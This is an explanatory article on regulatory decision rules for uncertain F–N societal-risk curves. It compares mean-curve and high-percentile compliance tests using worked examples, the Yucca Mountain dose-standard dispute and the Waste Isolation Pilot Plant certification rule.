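# Judging compliance when an uncertain F–N curve crosses an acceptance line

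## Risk curves, acceptance lines and the two kinds of uncertainty

An F–N curve is a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. It describes societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, rather than the risk to one person at one place. Replacing a house beside a chemical works with a block of flats leaves the risk to any one resident unchanged but raises the societal risk, because the same explosion would kill more people. Authorities compare the curve with an acceptance line on the same graph, which the curve should not cross. *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from Delft University of Technology, mentions such lines for industrial sites in the Netherlands, for dams in the United States and Canada, and for chemical hazards in Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Their legal force differs by country.

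The comparison is easy when there is only one curve. But nobody knows the exact frequency of a rare disaster, and an analysis that accounts for this uncertainty produces many possible curves, some of which may lie below the line and others above it. The regulator then needs a decision rule that specifies which curve, or what share of the curves, must lie below the line for the activity to comply. Several such rules exist, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

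### From a list of accidents to a curve

Analysts in the nuclear industry introduced the F–N curve in the 1960s, according to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. The usual account of what it represents comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and damage.

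An imaginary storage site has three accident scenarios. A hose leak kills 2 people and happens about once in 1,000 years, a pipe rupture kills 20 about once in 10,000 years, and a tank burst kills 200 about once in 100,000 years. To obtain the curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios by number of deaths and adds up their frequencies, starting with the deadliest, because an accident that kills 200 people is also an accident that kills 20 or more.

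| Scenario | Deaths N | Yearly frequency of the scenario | F(N): yearly frequency of N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hose leak | 2 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.11 × 10⁻³ |
| Pipe rupture | 20 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tank burst | 200 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

These numbers form a staircase on the graph. It runs flat at 1.11 × 10⁻³ up to 2 deaths, drops to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and stays there up to 20, drops again to 10⁻⁵, and ends at 200. Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth curve through the steps because, they argue, each scenario is a category. "Pipe rupture", for example, covers breaks of many sizes, each with a slightly different death toll. Both axes are logarithmic because the frequencies and the death tolls each span several powers of ten.

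The same list also gives the expected number of deaths per year, here 0.006. This equals the area under the staircase on ordinary axes, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains. The expected number does not show how the deaths are divided between small and large accidents. Each of the three scenarios contributes 0.002 deaths per year, so a site where only hose leaks could happen, but three times as often, would have the same expected number with no chance of a disaster. Kaplan and Garrick therefore object to the formula "risk is probability times consequence" and want to keep probability and consequence separate, as the curve does.

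A weakness of the method is that no list of scenarios is complete. Critics raised this against the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the analyst can add a residual category for scenarios nobody has thought of and estimate its frequency from the evidence, including the fact that none has happened so far. This quantifies the gap, but the quality of the estimate depends on the judgement behind it, and the absence of past events is weak evidence about very rare accidents.

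### The acceptance line

Most acceptance lines have the form

F(N) = C / N^a

which on logarithmic axes is a straight line, log F = log C − a log N. The constant C is the height of the line at N = 1, that is, the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least one death. The exponent a is the steepness. With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with a = 2 it must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls the first setting risk neutral and the second risk averse. The usual argument for aversion is that the public may regard a thousand deaths in one explosion as worse than a thousand deaths in separate traffic accidents.

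The steepness of an acceptance line can matter more than its height. Suppose C = 0.01. With a = 1, the limits at 2, 20 and 200 deaths are 5 × 10⁻³, 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the storage site lies below all three by a factor of four or five. With a = 2, the limits are 2.5 × 10⁻³, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The site still complies at 2 deaths, but its frequency is more than four times the limit at 20 deaths and 40 times the limit at 200. The Dutch line is this steep, with C = 10⁻³ and a = 2, though Dutch authorities use it as a reference and not as a hard limit. On some lines, the sloping part ends at a cut-off frequency or death toll.

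Choosing C is harder. One derivation that TU Delft reproduces starts from a ceiling on risk for the whole country and makes C inversely proportional to the number of independent sites that share that ceiling. The height of the line then depends on the size of the industry as well as on the plant under review. Another approach is to compare a project's risk with risks that society already tolerates. TU Delft describes how the engineers of a petrochemical storage project in Tokyo Bay convinced the regulator that their design was safe enough by plotting its calculated risk beside that of existing engineering works around the world. This comparison assumes that the risks of the existing works are acceptable and that the two sets of curves were calculated in comparable ways.

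### Chance and lack of knowledge

An analyst faces two kinds of uncertainty about accidents. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in whether and how an accident happens. Even someone who knew for certain that the pipe at the storage site ruptures once in 10,000 years on average could not say whether it will rupture next year. The F–N curve expresses this kind of uncertainty, because frequencies describe chance. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the right frequencies, models and consequences, which leaves the analyst unsure where the curve lies.

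The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture on reactor risk analysis, illustrates the difference with a safety relief valve. The number of times the valve operates before it fails is a matter of chance, while its true failure rate is a fixed quantity that engineers know only roughly. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the rate but not the role of chance. Two entries in the lecture show how much the amount of data matters. Explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials, and emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452. The estimated failure rates are close, at 0.4% and 0.3%, but one failure more or less would change the valve estimate by a third and barely change the generator estimate.

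Thin data are only one source of epistemic uncertainty, and perhaps the easiest to handle. The NRC lecture adds doubts about whether the list of scenarios is complete and whether the models are right. In one of its examples, analysts compared experiments with a formula for how fast fire spreads along electrical cables. To match the experiments, they had to multiply the formula's result by a factor with a median of about 15 and a 95th percentile of about 57, so the formula would have been badly wrong even with perfect input data.

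Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The NRC lecture gives the example of a crack in a weld, whose growth depends on the copper content of the metal and the shape of the flaw. These conditions vary by chance if the weld is picked at random from many, but for one particular weld they are facts that an inspector could in principle find out. The two kinds also mix, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The wind on a building varies by chance, but they note that engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so the engineers' description of that variation is itself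 uncertain.

An analyst who treats the condition of the welds as random averages over it and gets a single curve. A colleague who treats it as an unknown fact about this plant gets a spread of curves around the same average. This choice can decide the compliance verdict if the decision rule uses the spread, but it makes no difference if the rule uses only the average. Analysts in some fields therefore insist on keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, an American expert group on earthquake hazard, did so throughout its method and wanted users to see the epistemic part in full.

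### From one curve to a weighted family

Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of a repeated trial and "probability" for a degree of belief. They draw this distinction to make sense of a question that, they observe, analysts always get when presenting a risk curve, which is how confident they are in it. The question seems to make no sense if the curve already expresses a state of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick imagine running the same plant a great many times and counting how often each scenario occurs, which would produce one definite curve of frequencies. Because nobody has done this, the analyst is uncertain which curve it would produce, and expresses that uncertainty by giving each possible curve a probability.

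The result is a family of curves, each with a weight. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, calls this format "probability of frequency" and considers it more general than stating frequency or probability alone.

In practice, a computer builds the family of curves by sampling. The National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), a review of an underground repository for radioactive waste, describes the usual procedure. The analyst gives every uncertain input a probability distribution, draws one value for each input, calculates the complete risk curve from those values, and repeats the draw and the calculation many times. The closer together the curves are, the higher the confidence about where the true curve lies.

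A graph with a hundred curves is hard to read, so analysts summarise the family with a mean curve or percentile curves. The mean curve is the weighted average of the family's frequencies at each N. A percentile curve shows, at each N separately, the frequency that a stated share of the family does not exceed. For instance, the analyst is 90% confident at any given N that the true frequency is no higher than the 90th percentile curve. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the mean curve's height at each N equals the probability that an analyst would state if asked for a single number, so averaging the family gives back the single curve from which the analysis began.

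Both summaries work on vertical slices of the graph, which has an easily overlooked consequence. Suppose a site's analysts consider three curves possible, X, Y and Z, for accidents that kill 20 or 200 people. The acceptance line has C = 0.01 and a = 1.

| Curve | Weight | F(20) | F(200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Y | 30% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Z | 20% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
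| Mean curve | | 1.75 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 70th percentile curve | | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Acceptance line | | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The mean curve and the 70th percentile curve both lie below the line at both points, but Z crosses the line at 20 deaths and Y crosses it at 200, so curves with half the total weight cross it somewhere. This is possible because the 70th percentile curve coincides with Y at one point and with Z at the other, and is not itself a member of the family. "70% confident at each N" is therefore a weaker statement than "70% confident that the whole curve lies below the line", and a decision rule that mentions a percentile has to specify which one applies.

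### The example plant

A plant with a single type of accident avoids that complication. Suppose the accident always kills exactly 50 people and only its frequency is uncertain. Each possible F–N curve is then a flat line from 1 to 50 deaths. The acceptance line slopes downwards, so over this range it is lowest at N = 50, and only the accident's frequency and the limit at that point need to be compared. Suppose that limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or once in 5,000 years. A line with C = 0.01 and a = 1 gives this value, which is also the British criterion for an accident of that size.

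The uncertain frequency follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. Analysts often choose this distribution for failure rates because it excludes negative values and has a long tail towards high ones. It is fully defined by its median, here 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and its error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median, here 10. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, written by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring for NASA engineers, gives the formulas for the remaining values. The error factor equals exp(1.645σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, so σ is about 1.40. The mean equals the median times exp(σ²/2), or about 2.7 times the median.

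| Frequency of the accident | Per year | Once in | Against the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 years | below |
| Median | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 years | below |
| Mean | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,500 years | below |
| 95th percentile | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 years | above |

The mean is much higher than the median because the distribution has a long tail. A few very high frequencies with small weights pull the average up, and about three quarters of the family lies below the mean. Britton and colleagues find nearly the same ratio of mean to median in their own example, where a median of 50 and an error factor of 9 give a mean of 122. The gap grows as the uncertainty widens.

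The limit is four times the median, which puts it at about the 84th percentile of the family. So in the analysts' judgement, there is about a 16% chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit.

More operating experience will not resolve this soon, even though the uncertainty is reducible. If the true frequency were equal to the median, the chance of 50 years without the accident would be 99.8%. If it were at the 95th percentile, ten times higher, the chance would still be 97.5%. Fifty years without the accident would therefore barely change the relative weights of the two frequencies, so the regulator has to decide using roughly the current family of curves.

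The plant complies if the rule compares the mean curve with the line, but not if a high percentile curve, such as the 95th, must lie below the line. The Dutch authorities prescribe the calculation itself, so each site has one official curve and the regulator does not have to judge a family of curves. The British regulator compares a cautious best estimate with a guide line. The estimate is realistic where data allow and errs towards higher risk where they do not. The remaining option is to give the decision-maker the whole family and drop the pass-or-fail test. This fits Kaplan and Garrick's view that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable apart from the costs and benefits that come with it.

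## The case for comparing the mean curve with the line

A resident near the example plant may ask how likely the accident is next year. The analysts consider a wide range of frequencies possible, but they can still answer with a single figure, the mean. Supporters of the mean rule conclude that a regulator who wants to limit the chance of a disaster should compare the mean curve with the acceptance line.

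### The total-probability argument

The law of total probability states that the chance of an event is the average of its chances under each possible hypothesis, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. Suppose a family consists of the curves F₁, F₂ and so on, with weights p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Let A be the event that an accident kills N or more people next year. Then

P(A) = p₁ P(A | F₁) + p₂ P(A | F₂) + …

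If Fᵢ is the true curve and accidents happen independently at a constant rate, A has the probability 1 − exp(−Fᵢ(N)). For rare accidents this is almost the same as Fᵢ(N). At a frequency of once in 1,000 years, the two differ by 0.05%. Replacing one with the other gives

P(A) ≈ p₁ F₁(N) + p₂ F₂(N) + …

and the right-hand side is the mean curve at N. For the curves X, Y and Z and accidents with at least 20 deaths, the sum is 0.5 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.2 × 6 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.75 × 10⁻⁴, or about once in 5,700 years. Neither the median nor any other percentile has this property in general.

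Expected loss is also calculated from the mean frequency. The accident at the example plant kills 50 people and has a mean frequency of 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ per year, so the expected loss is 0.0067 deaths per year. Using the median frequency would give 0.0025, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. If a regulator licenses 1,000 such plants, each with its own independently uncertain frequency, it should expect about 13 accidents in a century, not the 5 calculated from the median. If the plants all share one modelling error instead, the expected number is still 13, but the actual number may be far from it. There would be about 5 accidents if every plant's frequency were at the median, and about 50 if every plant's were at the 95th percentile.

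Means are also easy to combine. The mean of the combined accident frequency at two sites is the sum of the sites' mean frequencies, whereas medians and other percentiles cannot generally be added this way. A regulator that divides a national ceiling among sites can therefore add the sites' means and compare the total with the ceiling.

The analyst has to average the model's results, not its inputs. Suppose a tank bursts only if two identical valves both fail, and the analyst is unsure of their shared failure probability, q. For a given q, the chance of a double failure is q². The mean of q² is higher than the square of the mean of q, because an unexpectedly high q affects both valves at once. If q has the error factor of 10 used for the example plant, the mean of q² is about seven times the square of the mean. An analyst who entered the mean of q into the model would understate the risk by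 that factor.

Under the mean rule, uncertainty counts against a plant only to the extent that it raises the mean. If engineers knew for certain that a second plant had a frequency of 1.33 × 10⁻⁴, it would receive the same verdict as the example plant, where there is a 16% chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit. Residents near either plant face the same chance of an accident next year. Anyone who wants the regulator to treat the two plants differently needs a reason other than that chance, such as the possibility of learning later that the regulator had licensed a plant far above the limit.

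### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses means

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted mean estimates in its 1986 safety goal policy, which sets numerical objectives for the risk of death among people near a reactor. The Commission considered mean values customary in cost-benefit analysis and correct for comparing risks of death.

The commission gave a fuller explanation in 2001, in its licensing rule for Yucca Mountain, a proposed underground repository for nuclear waste in Nevada. The State of Nevada (2005) quotes this explanation in its comments on a later rule. The commission's reasoning was the total-probability argument applied to doses. It treated the risk to a person as proportional to the radiation dose and to the probability of receiving it. A simulation of the repository produces many possible futures, each a curve of yearly dose over time, and nobody can show that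 any one of these curves describes the actual future. The commission therefore required the probability-weighted mean of the curves.

For reactors already licensed, the main text is Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how operators can use a risk analysis to justify a change to the plant. It too starts by comparing mean values with acceptance guidelines. The guidelines apply to the frequency of core damage and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC uses these two frequencies as stand-ins for its health objectives.

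When the mean lies close to a guideline, a single modelling choice can decide whether the result complies. In the foreword to NUREG-1855, a companion document on uncertainty, the NRC calls the effect of uncertainties on the comparison with the guidelines particularly important, and it draws attention to simplified models, bounding calculations and scenarios that analysts have screened out. The NRC also expects analysts to consider uncertainty when they interpret the findings, not only when they calculate them. An operator with a result near the guideline therefore cannot rely on the mean alone and has to explain which assumptions produced it.

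A mean also covers only the uncertainties that analysts have modelled. For failures that nobody has foreseen, the NRC relies on defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection. The guide lists four: a robust design, measures to prevent core damage, containment of the radioactive material, and protection of the public through remote siting, shelter and evacuation. An operator proposing a change must show that the layers remain reasonably balanced, and that judgement must not be based on the risk analysis alone. A very low calculated frequency of core damage, for example, would not by itself justify a weaker containment.

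### The dispute over Yucca Mountain

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation standard for Yucca Mountain, the NRC applies it when deciding on a licence, and the Department of Energy designs the repository and calculates the doses. Congress required the EPA to base its standard on the National Academy of Sciences' recommendations. In 2001 the EPA set a limit of 15 millirem per year for the first 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because the Academy had recommended testing compliance at the time of greatest risk, which might come only after several hundred thousand years.

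A millirem is a unit of radiation dose. The dispute involved no F–N curves, because the limit applies to the yearly dose to one hypothetical resident of the nearby Amargosa Valley, not to the number of people killed in an accident. But the Department of Energy's simulations produce a family of dose curves, which raises the same question of which statistic to compare with the limit.

| EPA rule | First 10,000 years | 10,000 to 1 million years |
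|---|---|---|
| 2001 standard | 15 millirem, mean | no limit |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem, mean | 350 millirem, median |
| 2008 final rule | 15 millirem, mean | 100 millirem, mean |

According to EPA's final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), the figure of 350 was the difference between the estimated levels of natural background radiation in Amargosa Valley and in Colorado. Under that limit, a resident of the valley in the far future would receive no more radiation from nature and the repository together than people elsewhere in the country receive from nature today. The agency argued that projections over a million years are too uncertain for a limit as strict as 15 millirem.

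EPA gave its reasons for using the median in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005), the proposed rule. The agency wanted a measure of "central tendency", a value near the bulk of the results, and worried that a few very high doses from unlikely scenarios would pull the mean away from it. This had already happened in some of the Department of Energy's results, where the mean dose exceeded the 95th percentile at some periods when a volcanic intrusion or human drilling disturbed the repository early. For example, if 97 of 100 simulation runs give 1 millirem and 3 give 1,000, the mean is about 31 while the 95th percentile is 1.

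The EPA also considered the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the doses, but found it too sensitive to tiny values. If nine runs give 100 millirem and a tenth gives 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero, the geometric mean is only 0.6 millirem. A dose of exactly zero has no logarithm. The median avoids both problems. For the first 10,000 years, the EPA kept the ordinary mean because it expected fewer extreme results over the shorter period.

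Nevada, which opposed the proposal, called the switch "statistical gerrymandering" in the letter accompanying its comments. In its legal argument, Nevada cited the Academy's explicit recommendation to compare mean values with the standard, although the EPA claimed that the Academy had not named a particular measure. Nevada also pointed out that the EPA had weighed many of the same arguments for the median in 2001 and chosen the mean. It then calculated the effect of the switch. In the Department of Energy's model, the mean at the time of the peak dose was about three times the median, so a limit of 350 millirem on the median was equivalent to about 1,000 millirem on the mean, almost 70 times the limit for the first 10,000 years. The model put the median peak at around 300 millirem, so the repository would narrowly meet the limit if the median were used and clearly exceed it if the mean were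 used. Nevada suspected that the EPA had chosen the standard for this reason.

Nevada objected that the median depends on how many runs give high doses but not on how high those doses are. If 151 of 300 runs stayed below 350 millirem and the other 149 gave doses that would kill everyone living nearby, the repository would still comply. The state also argued that the EPA was allowing for uncertainty twice, first by citing it as a reason for the high limit and then by choosing a statistic that discounts the high doses, where much of the uncertainty lies. This second argument seems sound. A regulator may have good reasons to relax a limit for the distant future, but the relaxation is easier to judge when it appears openly in the limit itself.

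The final rule adopted the arithmetic mean for the whole period. The EPA cited the Academy's recommendation as its main reason and added that the mean was consistent with its general standard for nuclear waste and with how it had applied that standard at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. It thus chose the mean mainly on legal grounds and did not rely on the total-probability argument.

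The EPA based its new limit of 100 millirem on international practice instead of background radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends this figure as the yearly limit for members of the public, and the NRC and the Department of Energy both use it. Many commenters had wanted 15 millirem throughout. Some also objected that the international figure covers all artificial sources combined, except medical and occupational exposure, so a single repository should be allowed only a share of it. The EPA replied that other sources near Yucca Mountain are currently negligible and that nobody can foresee future ones. Nevada disputed the first point in its 2005 comments, which list the contamination left by nuclear tests and waste disposal in the area.

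Switching from the median to the mean made the final rule stricter than the lower limit alone would have. The limit fell from 350 to 100 millirem, a factor of 3.5. But if the mean is three times the median, as in the 2005 model, the final rule was about ten times stricter than the proposal. On that model's results, the mean peak dose would have been around 900 millirem, nine times the new limit.

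### Whether a few extreme results should decide

The EPA's concern about extreme results applies equally to F–N curves. At the example plant, the highest 5% of the family contributes about 40% of the mean, and the highest 1% contributes about 18%. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the part of the distribution where the analysts have the least evidence.

A small doubt can change whether the plant complies. Suppose one of the analysts suspects a basic flaw in the plant's safety system. She gives the flaw a 1% probability and estimates that, if it exists, the accident would happen once in 100 years. The mean rises from 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while the median hardly moves. The plant fails the test once the probability of the flaw exceeds about 0.7%, and few experts would claim they can tell 0.5% from 1%.

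Supporters of the mean reply that these extreme possibilities have real probability. If the analysts believe there is a 1% chance of the flaw, the residents face the additional risk, and ignoring it would give them a wrong answer. Evidence can also sometimes reduce the doubt. Fifty years without an accident provide little evidence about frequencies as low as those in the original family, but they provide some evidence against a frequency of once in 100 years, which would give only a 61% chance of such a record. They would reduce the probability of the flaw from 1% to about 0.6% and bring the mean back to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, just below the limit.

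The State of Nevada made the same reply about the simulations. Each run is generally as likely as any other, and the calculation already gives unlikely events a low weight, so there is no basis for discounting the high results again because they are high. The state gave the example of a proposed levee. Engineers model five storms and obtain 0, 1, 4, 45 and 650 deaths. The median is 4, which might seem tolerable, but the mean is 140. The example assumes that the five storms are equally likely. If the worst one were much rarer than the others, the engineers would give it less weight, which would lower the mean without any need to switch to the median.

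The objection is stronger when the weights do not reflect what the analysts believe. Engineers often choose pessimistic inputs where they lack data, and the average of the results is then no longer the expected value. The EPA cited an international review of the Yucca Mountain calculations, which concluded that the reported mean was not a true mean in the statistical sense because the model mixed deliberately cautious assumptions with probability distributions. Nevada answered that the Department of Energy should then correct its model, and denied that the model was too cautious.

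Where possible, correcting an overly cautious model is better than using the median. The median reduces the influence of high results whether they come from excessive caution or from a real danger, and pessimistic inputs raise it too. But correcting the model takes work, and a regulator that treats the mean of a cautious analysis as the expected risk will sometimes reject plants that would pass with a mean based on realistic inputs.

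Sampling error can also distort the mean, because a simulation with few runs may contain too many or too few extreme results by chance. With 300 runs of the example plant, the typical error is about 14%, which matters near a limit. With 30,000 runs, it falls to about 1.4%. But running more simulations cannot determine whether the probability of the suspected flaw should be 0.5% or 1%.

A mean rule also needs a decision about which scenarios enter the model. The EPA let the Department of Energy leave out events with a chance of less than 1 in 100 million per year. Some commenters wanted to lower the threshold to 1 in 10 billion because the period had grown from 10,000 to a million years. Others wanted no threshold, arguing that a rare event's low probability already limits its influence on the mean. The agency kept its threshold because it considered rarer scenarios too speculative to analyse.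 Leaving them out probably has little effect on the mean dose. An event with a chance of 1 in a billion per year has about a 0.1% chance of happening within a million years, so it would have to cause a dose of 100,000 millirem per year to use up the limit of 100 by itself. Even after adopting the mean, the EPA guarded against speculation about extremes by restricting which scenarios went into it.

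One of Nevada's arguments against the median also counts against the mean. The state pointed out that 42% of the runs exceeded 350 millirem and argued that no site with a 42% chance of failure could be adequate. But such a site could still pass a test on the mean. If 42% of the runs gave 400 millirem and the rest gave 100, the mean would be 226, well below 350. Someone who finds this unacceptable wants a limit on the chance that the true value lies above the line, which a test on the mean does not provide.

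## The case for requiring a high percentile or a stated confidence

A regulator can limit the chance of licensing a plant whose true curve lies above the line by comparing a high percentile curve, rather than the mean curve, with the line. The example plant has only one type of accident, so under a 95th percentile rule it passes only if the analysts are at least 95% sure that the accident's true frequency is below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. They are 84% sure, so the plant fails.

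The main argument for such a rule is that the operator, rather than the people living nearby, should bear the consequences of uncertainty. The operator chose the site and the design, earns money from the plant, and decides how much to spend on tests and inspections, while the people living nearby decided none of this. If the evidence leaves open whether the accident happens once in 200,000 years or once in 2,000, supporters argue that the operator should make the plant safer or find out more before exposing anyone to the risk. They place the burden of proof on the operator, who must show more than that the frequency is probably below the limit.

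Supporters can also argue that a percentile rule gives some operators a reason to investigate their risk. Suppose a plant meets the mean rule but fails the 95th percentile rule, and its operator could commission a study that would reveal the exact frequency. Under the mean rule, the operator could only lose its licence as a result, whereas under the percentile rule the study could only help. This advantage doesn't apply to every plant, because one with a mean above the limit has a reason to investigate under the mean rule too, and one that already meets the percentile rule has no such reason under that rule.

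### Safety margins in measurement

Inspectors face a simpler version of the problem when they compare an uncertain measurement with a limit. The international guidance, JCGM 106 (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2012), distinguishes the consumer's risk, that an item passes although its true value breaches the limit, from the producer's risk, that an item within the limit fails. To reduce the consumer's risk, inspectors keep a margin, called a guard band, between the limit and the highest reading that counts as a pass.

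Suppose the limit for a pollutant in drinking water is 50 milligrams per litre, and the instrument's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A reading of 50 leaves a 50% chance that the true value is above the limit. To be 95% confident that the water complies, the inspector needs a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.3 milligrams per litre, and so passes only readings up to 46.7. The margin can also lie above the limit. Police who fine drivers only when the measured speed is well over the limit give the driver the benefit of the doubt, because the authority has to prove the breach.

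At the example plant, the uncertainty is a factor rather than a number of milligrams, so the margin is too. For 95% confidence, the margin equals the error factor, 10. The median can therefore be at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and the current median of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is 2.5 times too high. A plant that just met this requirement with the same error factor would have a mean of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, about a quarter of the limit. The operator could also leave the plant as it is and reduce the uncertainty. If the median stayed the same, an error factor of 4 would bring the 95th percentile down to the limit.

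If the regulator instead had to prove with 95% confidence that a plant exceeds the limit, the plant's median would have to be above 2 × 10⁻³. For any median between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻³, neither side could prove its case, and the verdict would depend on who has the burden of proof. For the water sample, the corresponding range is only 46.7 to 53.3 milligrams.

The parallel with measurement is imperfect because a laboratory can check its instrument's accuracy against samples of known concentration, but no reference plant exists for accidents that happen once in 20,000 years. The size of the margin therefore depends on the analysts' judgement. An overconfident analyst who reports an error factor of 4 instead of 10 gets the plant approved without making it safer or learning more about it.

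### The rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The best-documented American rule with a confidence requirement applies to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the Department of Energy buries plutonium-contaminated defence waste about 655 metres underground in salt. The EPA considered the repository unique and asked for high statistical confidence so that the results could support a decision to certify it.

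The curves in this rule plot radioactive releases, instead of deaths, on the horizontal axis and the probability of exceeding them on the vertical axis. Each release is the total over 10,000 years, in units that depend on the amount of waste in the repository. The chance of releasing more than 1 unit must not exceed 1 in 10, and the chance of releasing more than 10 units must not exceed 1 in 1,000. The allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 when the release grows tenfold, the same slope as the Dutch line for accidents.

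To produce one curve, the Department draws a value for each of more than 50 uncertain quantities, such as how easily plutonium dissolves in brine. It then uses those values to simulate 10,000 possible futures, which differ in chance events such as whether somebody drills into the repository.

*Results of performance assessments* (40 CFR 194.34, 2006) requires the Department to display the full range of curves. The Department must run enough of them that, at releases of 1 and 10 units, the highest curve has at least a 0.95 probability of exceeding the 99th percentile of the family. It must also show with at least 95% statistical confidence that the mean curve meets the limits.

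The required number of curves follows from a short calculation. At a given release, a randomly drawn curve has a 99% chance of lying at or below the 99th percentile. If the analyst draws n curves independently, the chance that all of them do so is 0.99ⁿ. The highest curve exceeds the 99th percentile in all other cases, so the rule requires

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

The smallest sufficient number is 299, regardless of the shape of the distribution or the number of uncertain quantities in the model. The Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014 for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) puts the number at 298, which gives a probability of 94.996%. The discrepancy makes no practical difference because the Department runs 300.

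The Department's draws are not fully independent, however, because the Department divides the range of each quantity into 100 equally probable intervals and takes one value from each. It does this three times. The EPA accepted the calculation because this method covers the range better than random draws.

The requirement about the highest curve ensures that the calculation covers the unfavourable end of the family of curves, but only the mean curve has to meet the release limits.

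### Results at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The repository has met the limits by a wide margin in every assessment so far. The table shows the release at which the mean curve reaches each of the two probabilities, with the upper 95% confidence limit on that mean. The figures up to 2014 come from the Department of Energy and the later ones from the EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (2022).

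| Assessment | Mean at probability 0.1 | Upper confidence limit | Mean at probability 0.001 | Upper confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First certification, 1998 | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.382 | 0.436 |
| 2004, corrected | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| 2009, updated | 0.090 | 0.100 | 1.100 | 1.770 |
| 2014 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.261 | 0.384 |
| 2019 | 0.069 | below 1 | 0.751 | below 10 |
| 2019, with the EPA's changes | 0.167 | below 1 | 1.766 | below 10 |
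| Release limit | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The EPA issued its latest recertification on 3 May 2022, based on the 2019 application, in which mean releases were about 15 and 13 times below the limits. Since then, the EPA has approved two replacement disposal areas, mainly to restore capacity lost after a radiological incident in 2014 (EPA, 2025). The next full application is due by 26 November 2026, according to the EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*.

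In the updated 2009 assessment, one of the 300 curves exceeded the limit of 1 unit at a probability of 0.1. The Department of Energy attributes this to the model overestimating how much contaminated brine could escape through a borehole. The EPA examined the curve and concluded that it did not affect compliance, which depends on the mean of the 300 curves. The repository would have failed that year if every curve had to meet the limits, but it would have passed under a 90th percentile rule, with releases of 0.16 and 1.0 units, the second slightly below the mean. With margins this wide, the choice between the mean and a high percentile has never affected the verdict.

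### Confidence in the mean and confidence in the plant

A regulator who asks for "95% confidence that the limit is met" may mean either of two very different things. The rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant requires confidence about the mean, which concerns sampling error. The Department calculates a mean curve for each of its three sets of 100 curves and derives the confidence limits from the differences between the three means. If the means are close together, the limits are narrow, even if the 300 curves are far apart.

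More runs reduce the sampling error but not the spread of the family of curves, because that spread represents what the analysts do not know about the plant. The table illustrates this with typical results for the example plant from simulations of three sizes. The confidence limits come from a normal approximation, which is rough for 30 runs.

| Runs | Upper 95% confidence limit on the mean | 95th percentile of the family | Limit |
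|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 300 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

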